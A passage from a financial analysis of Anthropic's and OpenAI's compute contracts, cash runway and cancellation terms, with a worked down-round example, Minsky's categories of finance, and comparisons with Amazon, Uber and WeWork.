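| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $161 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | $41 billion |

Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October. Its sales need to average 20% more than that in the first period and about twice that in the second. It will presumably sign more contracts for the 2030s, so the last row is a minimum.

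Ortutay expected Anthropic to run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more soon. The listing has since brought in $117.6 billion, and the company could now last for years without new investment. If sales stayed at $81 billion a year, other costs did not grow and the bills fell evenly within each period, Anthropic would use $12 billion in the first year and $58 billion a year after that. Starting from about $264 billion of cash and available credit, it would still have around $60 billion at the end of 2030. If sales halved and other costs stayed the same, the money would run out towards the end of 2029.

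Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. The shortage of compute in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that it had been cautious. But if it still plans this way, its low-growth scenario must now include sales of roughly $160 billion a year before 2030. Many of its compute orders are recent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from AIStockWire, a newsletter that tracks such contracts, found that Anthropic had signed or amended $245 billion of contracts after June.

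OpenAI has not published a total for its computing commitments. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts, based on suppliers' filings and company announcements. In July, The Information reported more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments, and 杨 cites a company estimate that its compute agreements will cost about $750 billion through 2030. These figures probably overlap almost entirely.

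The July presentation gives a larger figure of $856 billion for spending on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, compared with the $600 billion OpenAI gave investors in February. This plan can include spending for which OpenAI has not yet signed contracts. Stan points out that the February figure may have left out some infrastructure. If OpenAI spends $856 billion and burns only $278 billion, customers and the partners who finance its data centres must cover at least the other $578 billion.

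### Which bills a lab can escape

AIStockWire counts about $442 billion of non-cancellable contracts at Anthropic, which agrees with Tully's figure. They include promises to spend a minimum amount with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the compute. Anthropic could not end any of the contracts because of weak demand for Claude, but it can end them if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft does not deliver.

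Other contracts are easier to end. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Thirty more months would cost Anthropic $37.5 billion, but if it gave notice it would pay only about $3.75 billion, for the 90 days. SpaceX could also end the agreement, perhaps when Anthropic most needs the chips.

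Half of the $900.9 billion, about $451 billion, is for leases that had not started by the end of September. Anthropic can terminate some of these. Others depend on the landlord obtaining finance or permits, so a credit squeeze that hurt Anthropic might also cancel some of its commitments.

The terms of OpenAI's contracts are mostly unknown. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of contracts, mostly with Oracle and Microsoft, and partial cancellation rights for the remaining $42.4 billion. Kitson reports that critics doubt the company's "non-binding" spending commitments. Such commitments should worry an investor who values OpenAI for the capacity it has secured, but they would be the easiest for OpenAI to drop in a crisis.

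A lab that cannot cancel its data centre contracts may be able to rent out the capacity as cloud compute, as data centre tenants often do. Other labs may want the chips if only one lab is in trouble, but if demand for AI is weak everywhere, every lab will be trying to rent out capacity at once and the rent will not cover the cost. In early December, The Information was already advertising a report on unsold servers and falling rental rates beside its article *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

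A lab's last resort is to renegotiate with its suppliers. A supplier may accept slower payment because it would recover less if the lab went bankrupt, and Oracle, which has about $300 billion of contracts with OpenAI, would have little choice. Partners have already changed terms in calmer conditions. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the guarantee Nvidia finally signed in August covers only the first 4.25-gigawatt phase of OpenAI's planned eight-gigawatt site in Ohio. Cutting an unbuilt project is much easier than walking away from one where the supplier has already installed the chips.

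### A down round, step by step

A hypothetical lab has 1 billion shares. Founders and staff own 900 million, and earlier investors own 100 million preferred shares bought at $100 each. The lab needs another $10 billion, but new buyers will pay only $40 a share.

The lab would have issued 100 million shares at $100 each, but at $40 it has to issue 250 million, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

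The earlier investors may have protection against this, in the form of a better rate for converting their preferred shares, which is normally one for one. Under the most common formula, with shares in millions:

> new conversion price = old price × (existing shares + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) ÷ (existing shares + new shares issued)
>
> 100 × (1,000 + 100) ÷ (1,000 + 250) = 88

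Each preferred share now converts into 100 ÷ 88, or about 1.14, ordinary shares, so the earlier investors get almost 14 million extra shares. A harsher and rarer term, the full ratchet, lowers the conversion price to $40 and gives them 150 million extra.

| Terms of the $10 billion sale | Founders' and staff's percentage afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| $100 a share | 82% |
| $40 a share, no protection | 72% |
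| $40 a share, common formula | 71% |
| $40 a share, full ratchet | 64% |

The extra shares also dilute the new buyers, so they will ask for a price below $40, which triggers a further adjustment. To avoid this, new buyers often insist that earlier investors give up their protection before the sale. Amazon's OpenAI shares carry some protection of this kind.

A fall in the share price also hurts staff who hold options. An option to buy a share for $80 is worth exercising when the price is $100, but it is worthless as pay when the price is $40. Unless the lab lowers the exercise price, at the other owners' expense, its best researchers can get new options on much better terms at a rival.

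Shareholders then write down their stakes. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, recorded its OpenAI shares at $99.6 billion in September and bought another $10 billion in October. If OpenAI sold shares at half the March price, SoftBank would lose about $55 billion on paper, turning its $45 billion gain into a loss of roughly $10 billion. Under its own 25% borrowing limit, it could also borrow almost $14 billion less, so it would have less to invest when OpenAI most needed the money.

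Yet the invented lab receives its $10 billion in every row of the table. A down round moves ownership from existing investors and staff to new investors, and a company with a sound business can recover from it. It becomes dangerous if staff departures weaken the products, sales fall and the next round is priced even lower.

### Minsky's three kinds of finance

The American economist Hyman Minsky, who studied how booms turn into crises, sorted borrowers by whether their income covers their debts. In hedge finance, income covers both interest and principal. In speculative finance, it covers only the interest, so the borrower must keep replacing old loans with new ones. In Ponzi finance, a term Minsky used without implying fraud, it covers neither, and the borrower has to borrow more or sell assets to pay the interest. He argued that long periods of calm tempt firms and lenders away from hedge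 finance and towards Ponzi finance, until higher interest rates or a loss of confidence force many of them to sell assets at the same time.

By this test Anthropic is a hedge borrower. It owes $6.2 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in nine months. Most of its accounting losses are non-cash and don't reduce the money it has to pay lenders, although Ortutay infers from those losses that its means of paying interest and principal are limited.

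The answer changes if Anthropic's compute contracts count as debts, as they arguably should when it has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. In that case, Anthropic covers next year's payments only if its sales keep growing. A separate company has also done some of the borrowing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom. That company can pay its lenders only as long as Anthropic makes its lease payments.

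OpenAI's income does not cover its running costs, so it could pay interest only out of investors' money, which makes any debt it takes on Ponzi finance in Minsky's sense. The company has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, but Dina reports that it plans to use debt markets to fund its growth.

Most of OpenAI's money has come from selling shares, though, and Minsky's scheme does not fit that money. OpenAI owes no interest on shares and has no date by which it must repay them. If investors stop buying them, it can spend its savings and has two or three years to cut costs, raise prices or find other investors. A firm that had borrowed the same $130 billion for one year at a time could fail within months. Selling shares delays the crisis but does not remove its cause, because OpenAI still has to pay its suppliers on time.

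Minsky's scheme fits SoftBank better than OpenAI, because SoftBank borrowed heavily to buy OpenAI shares that pay no dividends. Some of the fragility he described has therefore moved from OpenAI to its shareholder.

### Amazon, Uber and WeWork

Three earlier companies lost money for years and then found investors reluctant to fund them. The table compares how much cash each had at that point with how much it was using, and makes the same comparison for OpenAI in December 2026.

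| Company | Cash and similar investments | Net loss | Cash used in a year | Runway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, end of 2000 | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.3 billion | About 4 years |
| Uber, end of 2019 | $11.3 billion | $8.5 billion | $4.9 billion | 2.3 years |
| WeWork, June 2019 | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion (2018) | – | A few months |
| OpenAI, December 2026 | $130 billion | – | $45 billion | 2.9 years |

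Amazon sold about $680 million of convertible notes in February 2000, weeks before technology shares began to collapse. That June Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon would run out of cash within a year unless it found new financing. Its share price fell by more than 90% from its peak. But Amazon's cash burn was far smaller than its net loss, and customers paid for goods before Amazon paid its suppliers. It laid off about 1,300 people in early 2001, made its first quarterly profit at the end of that year and never needed another large share sale. The notes gave Amazon time to become profitable, and the gross profit it earned on its sales helped it do so.

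Uber met resistance from investors before it listed. In January 2018 a group led by SoftBank bought existing shares at a valuation of about $48 billion, some 30% below the previous round, and put $1.25 billion into new shares at the old price. Uber listed in May 2019 and raised $8.1 billion. When the pandemic reduced demand for rides a year later, it cut about a quarter of its staff and sold its costly self-driving unit. Because Uber's drivers own their cars and are paid per trip, much of its cost fell with its sales. It made its first annual operating profit in 2023.

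WeWork rented offices on long leases, often fifteen years, and rented them out by the month or year. SoftBank valued it at $47 billion in January 2019. Investors who read its prospectus that summer objected to the losses and to the founder's control, and WeWork withdrew its planned listing in September. Within weeks it was almost out of cash, and SoftBank rescued it at a valuation of about $8 billion. WeWork listed in 2021 and went bankrupt in 2023. It used the bankruptcy courts to get out of many of its leases, and its shareholders lost nearly everything.

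Like Amazon, Anthropic has raised a great deal of money while its operations use little or no cash. OpenAI's runway is closer to Uber's, but a much smaller share of its costs than of Uber's may fall if customers leave, because it has ordered compute years ahead. Their advance commitments make both labs look more like WeWork, which had promised landlords $47 billion, about 15 times its annualised revenue in the first half of 2019. Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI's signed contracts about 18 times.

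The labs have much more cash relative to those promises than WeWork did. WeWork's cash would have covered 5% of its leases. OpenAI's would cover 18% of its contracts, and Anthropic's cash and credit line together would cover 29%. Growth distinguishes them less, since WeWork's revenue was doubling every year when investors turned it down. The companies differ more in how much they spend relative to revenue. WeWork's costs were almost twice its revenue in the first half of 2019. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's costs were about twice its revenue, even excluding pay in shares, while Anthropic nearly broke even.
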